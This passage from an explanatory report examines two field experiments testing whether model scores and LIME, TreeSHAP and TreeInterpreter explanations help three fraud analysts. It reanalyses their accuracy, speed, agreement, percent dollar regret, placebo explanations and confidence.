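Neither problem affects the main finding about speed, because the analysts were faster in all four conditions that included the score. The ranking of the explanation methods by speed is much less certain. Jesus and colleagues also warn that time was their most volatile measure, since a poor connection or an interruption could lengthen a review.

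### What the analysts thought of the explanations

After each transaction with an explanation, the analysts rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements were that the explanation covered all the relevant information, that it helped them decide faster, and that it was useful for making the decision.

| Statement | Difference between the three methods |
|---|---|
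| Covered all the relevant information | Not significant (p = 0.238) |
| Helped me decide faster | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Was useful for the decision | Significant (p < 0.01) |

The analysts rated LIME, whose explanations varied least, significantly worse for speed than TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter (p < 0.01 for both). TreeInterpreter received the most positive answers, especially on usefulness, but no two methods differed significantly on usefulness. Many answers were neutral, and hardly any were at either end of the scale.

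These opinions partly match the average review times, since TreeInterpreter, the most popular method, had the fastest reviews of the three and LIME, the least popular, had the slowest. They do not match accuracy, since TreeInterpreter had the lowest accuracy and LIME had the lowest false positive rate. The differences in accuracy were not significant, so the experiment does not show that the analysts preferred a worse method, but it gives merchants little reason to choose a method based on analysts' preferences.

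The ratings also cannot show whether the analysts felt better informed with an explanation than without one. Every statement they rated was about the explanation itself, so the researchers could not collect ratings in the first two stages, when the analysts saw no explanations.

### Agreement between the analysts

Jesus and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. The simpler one is average pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of analysts who made the same decision about the same transaction. The other is Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts this figure for the agreement that would arise by chance:

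kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often the analysts choose each option. If they approve a share *a* of all purchases, two decisions made at random at that rate would match with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

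| Condition | Pairwise agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.67 | 0.41 |
| Score | 63.33 | −0.02 |
| Score and LIME | 84.62 | 0.53 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 69.23 | 0.30 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 64.10 | 0.15 |

Agreement appeared to fall to chance level when analysts saw the score, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Agreement was higher with all three explanation methods than with the score alone, but only LIME had higher agreement than the data-only condition.

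These figures rest on few transactions. The researchers say that the agreement set was about 12.5% of the transactions in each stage, but they do not give the exact number. It is possible to infer it from the percentages. With three analysts and two options, either all three agree or two agree against one. All three pairs match in a unanimous case, and one pair out of three matches in a split case. If *u* is the share of unanimous cases, then:

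pairwise agreement = *u* + (1 − *u*) / 3

A pairwise agreement of 76.67% therefore means that 65% of cases were unanimous, and 63.33% means that 45% were. The smallest set that gives these shares has 20 transactions, 13 of them unanimous in the data-only arm and 9 in the score arm. Larger multiples of 20 would also fit, but 20 is the closest to 25, which is 12.5% of 200.

The same calculation gives unanimous shares of 10/13 for LIME, 7/13 for TreeInterpreter and 6/13 for TreeSHAP. Each set could have had 13, 26 or 39 transactions, and 39 is the closest to 12.5% of 300.

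With so few cases, a single transaction can change kappa considerably. In the score arm, three analysts reviewing 20 shared transactions would have made 60 decisions. Jesus and colleagues say that 77% of the decisions were approvals, which fits 46 approvals and 14 declines. Chance agreement is then 64.2%, slightly above the observed 63.3%, so kappa is −0.02. If all three analysts had declined one of the purchases that two approved and one declined, kappa would have risen to 0.15, the same value as for TreeSHAP.

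The fall from 0.41 to −0.02 amounts to four fewer unanimous cases out of 20. With chance agreement treated as fixed, the fall is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is not quite significant even at the 0.10 level. Whether chance could explain the difference between LIME and TreeSHAP depends on the size of the sets, which is unknown. A difference of 30 versus 18 unanimous cases out of 39 would be hard to attribute to chance, but 10 versus 6 out of 13 would not.

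Jesus and colleagues give no confidence intervals for kappa, and reliable ones would be difficult to calculate. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated ratings to see how often such intervals contain the true value. The standard formula often produced intervals that were too narrow. Bootstrap intervals, which come from recalculating kappa on many random resamples of the cases, worked much better. They were less reliable with three raters than with five or ten, and less reliable with smaller samples. The smallest sample in the simulations had 50 cases, more than twice the likely size of the agreement set in the first two arms.

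Kappa can also be low because people choose one option most of the time. In *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability*, Torsiello, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) had three observers record whether goats had uneven udders. In one group of 44 goats, pairwise agreement was 86%, but Fleiss' kappa was slightly below zero. Torsiello and colleagues recommend measures that are less sensitive to this, such as the Brennan-Prediger coefficient, which sets chance agreement at 50% when there are two options.

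On that measure, the fraud analysts' agreement would be 0.53 with the data only, 0.27 with the score, 0.69 with LIME, 0.38 with TreeInterpreter and 0.28 with TreeSHAP. The arms rank in the same order as before, but agreement in the score arm no longer seems to have broken down completely. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the small agreement set and the high share of approvals had exaggerated the fall.

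### Limitations and the trade-off between speed and accuracy

The experiment's main limitation was that few analysts took part and they had little time, which restricted the sample size and made small effects hard to detect. The researchers also could not control how difficult each transaction was, how closely the analysts looked at each kind of information, or how fast their connections were. According to the paper, only large randomised trials could even out these differences. The researchers tested only one explanation format, so a different layout or number of features might have changed the results.

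Jesus and colleagues suggest that extra information from the model may make analysts faster but less accurate. They warn merchants against adopting popular explanation methods without testing them. They also conclude that analysts made significantly better decisions with the data alone than with information from the model. Their tests don't fully support this conclusion, because analysts were significantly more accurate with the data alone than with the score alone, but not significantly more accurate than in any of the explanation conditions.

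The cost of the trade-off is easier to see as an hour of work at the average speed and accuracy in each condition.

| Condition | Decisions per hour | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 61 | 38 | 23 |
| Score | 81 | 41 | 40 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 79 | 47 | 32 |

With the score alone, an analyst would make about 20 more decisions an hour than with the data alone, but only about four of those would be right. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the merchant urgently needs to clear a queue.

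The explanation conditions fit the idea of a trade-off less well. With TreeInterpreter, analysts were faster and more accurate on average than with the score alone. With TreeSHAP, they were almost as fast as with the score alone and, at an even mix, less than a point less accurate than with the data only. If those averages reflected real effects, a merchant who already displays scores would have good reason to add TreeSHAP explanations, which would improve accuracy and slow analysts only slightly. But the experiment was too small to confirm the gain in accuracy over the score alone.

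## The design of the second experiment, 2022 to 2024

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the test with the same merchant, fraud model and three analysts, but made it larger and closer to the analysts' ordinary work. They drew on the merchant's records of 231,362 transactions from 26 September to 20 November 2019. They kept the same explanation methods and format so that the two experiments would be comparable.

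### What changed and why

The researchers kept the true fraud rate of 15% instead of the first experiment's even mix of fraudulent and legitimate transactions, because an artificial mix might change how analysts treat the transactions and would distort measures such as accuracy.

The analysts could also escalate a transaction, as they can in the live system but could not in the first experiment. The researchers were also interested in the escalation rate as a sign of how unsure the analysts were.

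Each arm had 500 transactions, up from 200 or 300 in the first experiment, to make smaller differences detectable. But each arm contained fewer frauds, about 75 at a base rate of 15%, compared with roughly 100 or 150 in the first experiment. Counts in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, imply 74 or 75 frauds in each of the three arms with real explanations.

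The second experiment could therefore measure the false positive rate more precisely than the first, but it could measure recall less precisely. If recall is near 50% in two arms, the difference in recall between them has a 90% margin of error of about 13 percentage points. For a false positive rate near 10%, the margin is about 3 points. Amarasinghe and colleagues give power calculations for decision time but not for recall.

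The analysts in every arm answered the same questions after each decision. They rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were and whether they had enough information to decide, and indicated which data they had used. This let the researchers check whether an explanation made analysts more confident than the score alone did, which they could not do in the first experiment.

After the last arm, the researchers interviewed each analyst informally. They asked how the analysts had approached the task, what they had been trying to achieve, and how much the experiment had differed from reviewing live transactions. They also asked how the explanations had affected the analysts' decisions and how to design better explanations.

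### The two placebo arms

An explanation might affect analysts simply by being on the screen, whatever features it lists. For example, it could prompt them to think harder about a purchase. To test this, the researchers added two arms with placebo explanations, which looked like the real ones but did not come from an explanation method.

In the random arm, each explanation listed six features picked at random from those the model uses. If every feature was equally likely to appear, fewer than a third of these explanations would have contained any of TreeSHAP's top six. The random explanations could still look plausible, because the merchant's model uses a carefully chosen set of features.

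The explanations in the irrelevant arm were meant to look wrong. The researchers listed 28 details that an analyst could verify on the page but that were uncorrelated with fraud, and the explanation for each transaction showed six of them, chosen at random. The list included the seconds of the timestamp, the last two digits of the IP address, the house number and the number of cents in the price. An explanation of the headphone order might have shown "Seconds in purchase time: 42" in red. A few items were less obviously absurd, such as whether the buyer's first name appears in the email address.

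The researchers mixed the two placebo arms so that the analysts would not see one irrelevant explanation after another and start to treat them differently.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) say in *Beyond Satisfaction* that few studies of AI explanations include a placebo. Their experiment illustrates why one is useful. They had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension, with informative explanations, empty ones (the placebo) or none. In a later test without help, people who had seen informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen empty ones, but the two groups were equally satisfied with their explanations.

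Unlike these empty explanations, the fraud placebos could mislead an analyst, because the researchers coloured each feature red or green at random. If analysts did better with TreeSHAP than with a placebo, TreeSHAP might have helped them or the placebo might have misled them. Comparing both with the score-only arm would help to separate these two effects.

### Seven arms and five hypotheses

| Arm | What the analysts saw | Stage |
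|---|---|---|
| Data only | Transaction data | 1 |
| Score | Data and model score | 2 |
| TreeSHAP | Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 3 (first) |
| TreeInterpreter | Data, score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 3 |
| LIME | Data, score and LIME explanation | 3 |
| Random | Data, score and six random model features | 3 (last) |
| Irrelevant | Data, score and six irrelevant details | 3 (last) |

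Amarasinghe and colleagues set out five hypotheses:

1. Analysts perform better with the model score than with the data alone.
2. Analysts perform better with an explanation than with the score alone.
3. Explanations make analysts more confident, so they escalate fewer transactions.
4. The effect of an explanation depends on the method that produced it.
5. Placebo explanations are worse than real ones.

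The second hypothesis was the main one. The researchers expected explanations to draw analysts' attention to the relevant data and help them decide when to override the score.

The researchers compared average decision times and percent dollar regret with t-tests, and rates such as accuracy and recall with chi-squared tests. As in the first experiment, they called a result significant if its p-value was below 0.10, and they mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The seven arms form 21 pairs, so if all the arms had the same effect, about two pairs would still differ significantly on any given measure by chance.

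### Randomising transactions instead of people

The experiment had only three analysts, too few to split into separate groups for each arm, so the researchers randomised the transactions instead. Every analyst worked through the arms in the same order. Randomisation spreads easy and difficult purchases evenly across the arms, apart from chance differences, but it does not remove the effects of practice, boredom or fatigue, which depend on when an arm took place.

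The order matters most for the placebo arms. The analysts had seen about 1,500 real explanations in this experiment alone before they reached those arms. Amarasinghe and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts could have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by then. If so, a placebo would slow them down less than it would have at the start of the third stage.

The AAAI version of the paper adds a regression model of decision time that controls for the analyst and the value of the transaction, so that differences in speed between analysts are not mistaken for an effect of the explanations. The model cannot separate the effect of an arm from that of its place in the order, because all three analysts went through the arms in the same order.

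The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment. In their normal work, they periodically hear how well they are doing and which transactions they got wrong. The experiment therefore tested how analysts use explanations before they have had a chance to learn when those explanations are reliable.

### Percent dollar regret

Percent dollar regret (PDR) measures the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It starts from the revenue that the merchant can expect from each decision on a purchase worth *v* dollars:

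| | Analyst approves | Analyst declines |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | (1 + λ)*v* | (1 − β)*v* + (1 − δ)λ*v* |
| Fraudulent | −α*v* | 0 |

Here λ is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the current purchase. When an analyst declines a legitimate purchase, β is the chance of losing the sale and δ is the chance of losing the customer. The sale may survive because the buyer can try another card. The missed-fraud weight, α, covers the lost goods and the card processor's surcharge. It also covers the longer-term risks that lax checks attract more fraud and that card processors penalise merchants with high fraud rates.

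The cost of an error is the revenue from the right decision minus the revenue from the wrong one. For each dollar of the purchase, this gives:

- declined legitimate purchase: (1 + λ) − (1 − β) − (1 − δ)λ = β + δλ
- approved fraud: 0 − (−α) = α

PDR adds up these losses and divides them by the revenue from perfect decisions, which would approve every legitimate purchase and decline every fraud:

PDR = [ Σ (β + δλ)*v* over declined legitimate purchases + Σ α*v* over approved frauds ] / Σ (1 + λ)*v* over all legitimate purchases

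The researchers chose the following values.

| Parameter | Value | Source | Other values tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term customer value (λ) | 3 | Customers returned 2.3 times on average within a year; the researchers extended this to several years | 0, 1, 5 |
| Missed-fraud weight (α) | 3 | Analysts' view that missing a fraud is worse than blocking a sale | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| Chance of losing the sale (β) | 0.5 | The data could not settle it, so the researchers treated both outcomes as equally likely | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
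| Chance of losing the customer (δ) | 0.1 | Analysts' report that the merchant is confident of keeping its customers | 0, 0.05, 0.2 |

With these parameters, a wrongly declined sale costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value, and a missed fraud costs 3 times its value.

Suppose an analyst reviews eight legitimate and two fraudulent purchases of $100 each, and declines one legitimate purchase and approves one fraudulent one. Perfect decisions would have earned 8 × $100 × 4 = $3,200. The declined sale loses $80 and the missed fraud loses $300, so PDR is $380 / $3,200, or 11.9%.

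The paper lists the missed-fraud weight as −3. That value is correct for the revenue from an approved fraud, but the PDR formula requires +3, because a negative weight would make missed frauds reduce the regret.

PDR is a share of current and expected future spending, though it is easy to mistake for a share of current sales alone. The $3,200 in the example consists of $800 that the eight genuine customers are spending now and $2,400 that the merchant expects in future. The $380 loss is nearly half of the current spending.

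It also helps to know what PDR would be without any skill. If all purchases had the same value and 15% were fraudulent, approving everything would give a PDR of 13.2% and declining everything would give 20%. More generally:

PDR = 13.2% × share of frauds approved + 20% × share of legitimate purchases declined

A missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a declined sale of the same value. But legitimate purchases outnumber frauds by more than five to one, so a one-point rise in the false positive rate adds more to PDR (0.20 points) than a one-point fall in recall (0.13 points).

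Real purchases differ in value, which makes PDR volatile. Missing one $2,000 fraud costs $6,000, as much as wrongly declining 75 orders of $100.

### How escalated transactions count

PDR has no separate entry for escalation. The researchers assumed that the senior analyst always reaches the right decision, so an escalated transaction never adds to the lost revenue, but they added 600 seconds to its decision time. Both rules came from discussions with the analysts.

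The time added for each escalation has a large effect on the averages. Each percentage point of escalations adds six seconds to an arm's mean decision time. An analyst who spent 50 seconds on each of 100 transactions and escalated four of them would have a mean of 74 seconds. The reported times therefore combine measured time with an assumption about how long senior analysts take.

An analyst could also achieve a perfect PDR of zero by escalating everything, but this would take more than ten minutes per transaction. A low PDR is therefore a good result only if the decision time is reasonable too.

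### Testing other parameter values

Amarasinghe and colleagues recalculated PDR for all 320 combinations of the values in the table. The cost of a missed fraud ranged from less than that of a declined sale of the same value (1 against 1.6) to 20 times as much (6 against 0.3). No combination produced a significant difference in PDR between any arms.

This is good evidence that the researchers' choice of weights did not hide a significant difference, but much weaker evidence that the arms were equally good, because PDR is imprecise with 500 transactions. Martin and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence interval of 6.8% to 11.2% for the score-only arm, which is wide given that approving everything would give about 13%. A moderate difference between two arms could easily fail to reach significance whatever the weights.

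The researchers also tried escalation charges of 0 and 1,800 seconds, but these could not change the result because the charge is not used to calculate PDR. They do not report whether the differences in decision time would have held with a different charge.

### How far to trust the parameters

Amarasinghe and colleagues set the parameters after the experiment. Researchers who have already seen the decisions could, even unintentionally, choose weights that favour a particular result. The sensitivity analysis largely removes this concern for the comparisons between arms, since none of the other weights tested would have changed the conclusion. It does not make the PDR figures themselves reliable, because they depend directly on the weights.

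Only one of the values, long-term customer value, rests on transaction data, and the researchers extrapolated it from a single year. The analysts know how fraud review works, but it is less clear that they know how many customers leave after a declined payment. They also helped set the weights used to judge their own decisions.

Industry figures are a rough check on the missed-fraud weight. Security Magazine's *Retail Fraud Attempts Double Year-Over-Year and Triple Since 2017* (2019) reports a survey by LexisNexis, a seller of fraud-prevention services, in which US merchants lost $3.13 for every dollar of fraud. The survey dates from the same year as the transactions, and its figure is close to the researchers' 3. By 2026 the US figure had risen to about $5.13 (LexisNexis Risk Solutions, 2026), which is still within the range the researchers tested. But these are averages across many merchants,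 and this merchant's costs could be quite different.

Another problem is that PDR counts revenue instead of profit. If the merchant keeps 25 cents of each dollar as profit, the $80 of revenue lost by declining a $100 order is only $20 of profit. If the $300 loss from a missed fraud is a real cost, it would be 15 times as large as the loss from the declined sale, instead of 3.75 times. The sensitivity analysis also covers that ratio.

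The analysts did not know the weights when they made their decisions, and changing the weights afterwards cannot fix that. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers should tell participants how their decisions will be scored, and should use the same rule to motivate participants and to evaluate their decisions. Otherwise a decision that looks like a mistake may be a sensible choice under a different rule.

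The two rules can differ a great deal here. An analyst who wanted the lowest PDR and could not escalate would decline any purchase with more than a 21% chance of fraud, because above that point approving it has a larger expected loss than declining it. An analyst who wanted the highest accuracy would decline only above 50%, and so would approve a purchase with a 30% chance of fraud that the first analyst would decline.

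In the interviews, the analysts said they had tried to be as fast and precise as possible. Without the guidance their managers normally give, each analyst had to guess how much missing a fraud mattered compared with blocking a legitimate customer. This makes PDR a doubtful measure of the analysts' absolute performance, but less so of differences between arms, provided the analysts kept the same priorities throughout.

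## What the second experiment found

The model score made the three analysts faster, more accurate and more confident. Adding an explanation to the score made them more confident still, but it slowed them down and did not measurably improve their decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues report these results for the seven arms:

| Arm | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) | Escalated (%) | Declined (%) | Approved (%) | Mean time (seconds) | PDR (%) |
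|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6 | 48.6 | 18.7 | 5.9 | 22.4 | 71.7 | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Score | 82.2 | 49.3 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 80.8 | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| TreeSHAP | 81.9 | 38.4 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 13.7 | 83.1 | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| TreeInterpreter | 80.9 | 40.5 | 12.1 | 2.8 | 15.5 | 81.7 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| LIME | 83.2 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 12.2 | 85.2 | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| Random | 82.7 | 38.7 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 13.3 | 85.5 | 56.3 | 9.0 |
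| Irrelevant | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 85.8 | 62.2 | 9.7 |

A lower PDR is better, and the mean times include the 600 seconds added for each escalation.

If escalated transactions count as correct decisions, as they do in PDR, these percentages correspond to whole numbers of transactions in every arm. Recall would then include frauds that the analysts escalated as well as those they declined. The inferred counts are below, with the PDR each arm would have had if all purchases were worth the same amount.

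| Arm | Frauds declined or escalated | Legitimate purchases declined | PDR with equal values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 35 of 72 | 79 of 423 | 10.3 |
| Score | 37 of 75 | 51 of 425 | 9.1 |
| TreeSHAP | 28 of 73 | 45 of 425 | 10.1 |
| TreeInterpreter | 30 of 74 | 51 of 423 | 10.2 |
| LIME | 29 of 75 | 38 of 425 | 9.9 |
| Random | 29 of 75 | 40 of 422 | 10.1 |
| Irrelevant | 23 of 77 | 40 of 423 | 11.5 |

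Rates calculated from the counts match all the published rates except two false positive rates, which the counts put at 8.9% for LIME and 9.5% for the random arm. The counts also give the paper's p-values for the score's effects on accuracy and escalation.

### What the score changed

With the score, the analysts' accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03). Almost all of the gain came from declining fewer legitimate purchases (51 instead of 79), while the share of frauds they stopped hardly changed. They also escalated less than half as often (p = 0.003), and their mean decision time fell from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds (p = 0.0001).

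PDR fell from 9.5% to 8.9%, which was not a significant change. Amarasinghe and colleagues say the drop was small because a missed fraud costs the merchant much more than a blocked sale of the same value, and the analysts missed about as many frauds with the score as without it.

This is only part of the explanation, because blocked sales also count towards PDR and there were far fewer of them. If all purchases had been worth the same, PDR would have fallen by 1.2 points, twice the actual drop. The rest of the difference must come from which purchases the analysts got wrong.

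The experiment could not have detected either drop reliably. If PDR was about as uncertain in the data-only arm as in the score arm, PDR in the two arms would have had to differ by roughly 3 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The score may therefore have saved the merchant a worthwhile amount of money even though the experiment did not show it.

When Martin and colleagues recalculated the PDR for the score arm, they got 9.2% instead of 8.9%. They suggest that the two teams may have excluded different warm-up transactions or prepared the data differently, and note that the records for this arm were in a separate database. The discrepancy is small, but half the size of the apparent improvement over the data-only arm.

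### Approving everything would have been more accurate

About 85% of the transactions were legitimate, so an analyst who approved every one would have been right about 85% of the time. No arm was that accurate. The LIME arm came closest at 83.2%, and the data-only arm was more than eight points short.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) calls this kind of benchmark the rational agent baseline. It is the best average score someone could get if they knew how common each outcome is but nothing about the individual case. The analysts would have been more accurate if they had ignored the transaction page, the score and the explanations, and used only those frequencies.

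Declining purchases gives higher accuracy than approving everything only if more than half of the declined purchases are fraudulent, because each decline that stops a fraud adds one correct decision and each decline that blocks a real customer removes one. In this experiment, the fraudulent share of declined purchases (precision) ranged from 31% in the data-only arm to 43% with LIME.

A merchant would not want analysts to approve everything, because the two errors have different costs. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show that maximising accuracy is the same as minimising cost when both errors cost the same, which they argue is rarely true in practice. They surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of them, including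 FAccT, where Jesus and colleagues had presented the first experiment.

Under the researchers' cost estimates, declining a purchase pays off if the chance of fraud is above 21%, and precision was well above that in every arm. If every order were worth $100, stopping 37 frauds in the score arm would have saved the merchant $11,100, while declining 51 legitimate orders would have cost $4,080. Approving everything would have given a PDR of about 13.2%, compared with 9.1% for the analysts. Even the irrelevant arm, the worst on this measure, would have had a PDR of 11.5%.

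Accuracy is also a poor way to compare the arms with each other, because analysts can raise it just by declining fewer purchases. LIME had the highest accuracy of any arm and the worst PDR. Analysts in that arm declined the fewest purchases, so they blocked few customers but missed 46 of the 75 frauds. If every purchase had been worth the same amount, LIME's PDR would have been close to that of the other explanation methods, so the frauds that the LIME analysts missed were probably expensive.

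### No measurable benefit from explanations

None of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in PDR, accuracy, escalation or either error rate. Combining the methods into one group did not change this, and the methods did not differ significantly from each other.

The 90% confidence intervals for PDR that Martin and colleagues calculated overlap heavily:

| Arm | PDR (%) | 90% confidence interval |
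|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.2 | 6.8 to 11.2 |
| TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 7.8 to 11.6 |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 8.1 to 11.9 |
| LIME | 11.6 | 8.7 to 14.5 |

Based on the inferred counts, analysts made the right decision 82.0% of the time across the three explanation arms, compared with 82.2% with the score alone. The 90% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points, so a large gain or loss in accuracy is unlikely.

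Recall was lower when the analysts saw explanations. They stopped 87 of 222 frauds (39%), compared with 37 of 75 (49%) with the score alone. The drop could be due to chance (p is about 0.12), but the 90% confidence interval runs from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 1 point, so any effect of explanations on recall was more likely harmful than helpful. These calculations treat the decisions as independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

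Two of the researchers, Chen and Talwalkar, later concluded from this experiment and one on peer review that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making" (*Are model explanations useful in practice?*, 2023). The fraud results support the narrower conclusion that six coloured features from any of these three methods did not help these analysts review this merchant's transactions.

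### Where the time went

TreeSHAP added 16 seconds to the mean decision time compared with the score alone (p = 0.01), and TreeInterpreter added 14 (p = 0.03). LIME added 6 seconds, which was not significant. Part of each increase may come from the escalation rate rather than how quickly the analysts worked.

Subtracting 600 seconds times the escalation rate gives an estimate of the time the analysts themselves spent on each transaction. The estimates below use rounded published figures, so they could be off by about a third of a second.

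| Arm | Mean time (seconds) | Added for escalations | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Score | 51.3 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| TreeSHAP | 67.3 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| LIME | 57.7 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| Random | 56.3 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 62.2 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

The score saved 27.9 seconds per transaction, but about 22 of those came from fewer escalations. The analysts' own time fell by less than 6 seconds. A merchant's time savings would therefore depend on how long senior analysts really spend on each escalation. If an escalation took five minutes instead of ten, the score would save about 17 seconds.

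The evidence that explanations slowed the analysts down is stronger. They spent about 10 seconds longer on each transaction with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, 11 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter and 4 seconds longer with LIME. The added escalation time also makes the means much noisier, because one escalation adds as much time as a dozen ordinary reviews. Without it, the slowdown from TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter would probably be smaller but more clearly significant.

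The researchers estimated that the experiment had roughly a 70% chance of detecting the slowdown, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. If LIME truly added 6 seconds to the mean, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about a quarter of the time, so the result does not show that LIME is less of a burden than the other two.

The estimates hardly changed in the regression models that control for the analyst and the value of the transaction:

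| Comparison | Change in mean time (seconds) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Score vs data only | −27.9 | 0.001 |
| TreeSHAP vs score | +15.85 | 0.02 |
| TreeInterpreter vs score | +14.24 | 0.03 |

The researchers conclude that testing only three analysts does not invalidate their findings. That is true of the average across these three, but a regression cannot show how other analysts would respond.

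Explanations had a smaller effect on speed in a later study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues (2026). Typical review times were 0% to 16% longer with an explanation than without one, depending on the version of Shapley values, and only two of the eight versions had a clear effect. In the fraud experiment, TreeSHAP added 10 seconds, or about 26% of the time analysts took on their own. The 2026 study also used a different display, with four features in a bar chart and short written reasons.

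### Placebo explanations

Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the analysts performed about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones. PDR and error rates were similar in the two placebo arms, the score arm and the real explanation arms. When the explanation was six features picked at random, PDR was 9.0% and accuracy was 82.7%, both slightly better than with TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter.

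The irrelevant explanations may have done some harm. The analysts stopped 23 of 77 frauds (30%) in that arm, compared with 49% with the score alone. An ordinary test on the inferred counts gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.03, depending on the version used. This is weak evidence, because with so many pairs of arms and several measures, a few differences of this size would occur by chance. Red and green labels on the house number or the number of cents may plausibly have distracted the analysts from signs of fraud.

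The irrelevant explanations also slowed the analysts compared with the score alone (p = 0.08). Analysts took longer on average with TreeSHAP than with the random explanations (p = 0.08) and escalated a larger share of transactions (p = 0.03). The researchers suggest that the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the time they reached the placebo arms.

The breakdown of decision time does not support that suggestion. The difference in escalations accounts for 12 seconds, more than the whole 11-second gap between the TreeSHAP and random arms. The analysts' own time was about the same in both, 48 seconds with TreeSHAP and 49 with the random arm's irrelevant explanations. If they had stopped reading the explanations in the random arm, their time there should have fallen towards the 38 seconds of the score arm. Instead, it was the longest of any arm. Fatigue late in the experiment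 could also have slowed them, but the simplest interpretation is that they still read the explanations and got nothing useful from them.

Analysts took similar times with TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and random features, as would be expected if the slowdown came from reading and checking six extra items. They were quicker with LIME, perhaps because it often lists the same features, which would take less time to read once they were familiar.

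### Confidence without better decisions

The analysts chose the top confidence rating, "I'm sure", for 12% of decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With real explanations, they chose it for 27% to 36%, depending on the method. The AAAI version of the paper reports a combined rise of more than 10 points over the score arm (p < 0.001), slightly more than these preprint figures suggest.

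The analysts rated the information they had at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 43% of decisions with the data alone and 54% with the model's score (p = 0.002). Real explanations raised that share by about another 10 percentage points (p < 0.06).

Analysts' confidence doubled when they saw the score, which might have been justified because their accuracy also rose. Their confidence rose further with explanations, without a further rise in accuracy to justify it. The researchers found no link between confidence ratings and performance across the arms. The escalation rate was slightly higher with every explanation method than with the score alone, although the researchers had expected greater confidence to reduce escalations.

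Analysts were significantly less confident with placebo explanations than with real ones, and about as confident as with the score alone. They rated the information lower than in the data-only arm, even though they had the same transaction data and also the model score. They may have been rating the explanation rather than everything on the page. Yet they escalated less often in the placebo arms than in any other.

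The analysts could evidently tell that the placebo explanations were poor, so their ratings did measure something about quality, but the ratings did not predict the outcomes that matter to the merchant. A firm that tested explanations only by asking analysts about them would have concluded that TreeSHAP was clearly better than random features, even though the experiment found no evidence of this in the analysts' decisions.

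Other experiments have found the same pattern. In the study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, three of the eight versions of Shapley values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, although none improved accuracy. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment in which participants acted as conference organisers and matched papers to reviewers. Most who saw text highlighted by standard explanation methods found it helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score.

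Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that unearned confidence can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The fraud experiment produced little evidence of this. Analysts who accepted the score without thinking would probably have worked faster, but these analysts slowed down. Overconfidence could still do damage in ordinary work, for example if an analyst felt too sure of a decision to revisit it when new information arrived, but the experiment did not test this.

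### What the analysts said

In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described different ways of using the explanations. One used them to decide which parts of the transaction to look at more closely. Another considered them but disregarded any that made no sense. The third checked every item on the list against the transaction details.

Any of these habits could add time. Checking all six items is the most obvious example, since a random feature would take about as long to check as a relevant one. The second analyst would also have to read an explanation before rejecting it. Only the first approach could easily save time, and only if the explanation pointed to something the analyst would not have checked right away, but experienced reviewers probably already know where to look.

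Only one person used each approach, so the experiment cannot show which works best. The averages could also hide opposite effects, such as explanations helping one analyst and hurting another.

The analysts suggested two improvements. The first was to add context that would help them build trust over time, such as how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. For example, a note that a card is new to the shop would be more useful if it included how often such purchases had turned out to be fraudulent. The second was to use the explanations to change the page, so that the relevant details stood out and analysts could skip the rest. In the experiment, the explanation was an extra panel, and the transaction page was no shorter.

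The analysts also stressed that they normally learn a lot from feedback, which the experiment did not give them. They had little time to practise either. If they shared the work equally, each spent a little over two hours reviewing transactions with TreeSHAP before moving on to the next method.

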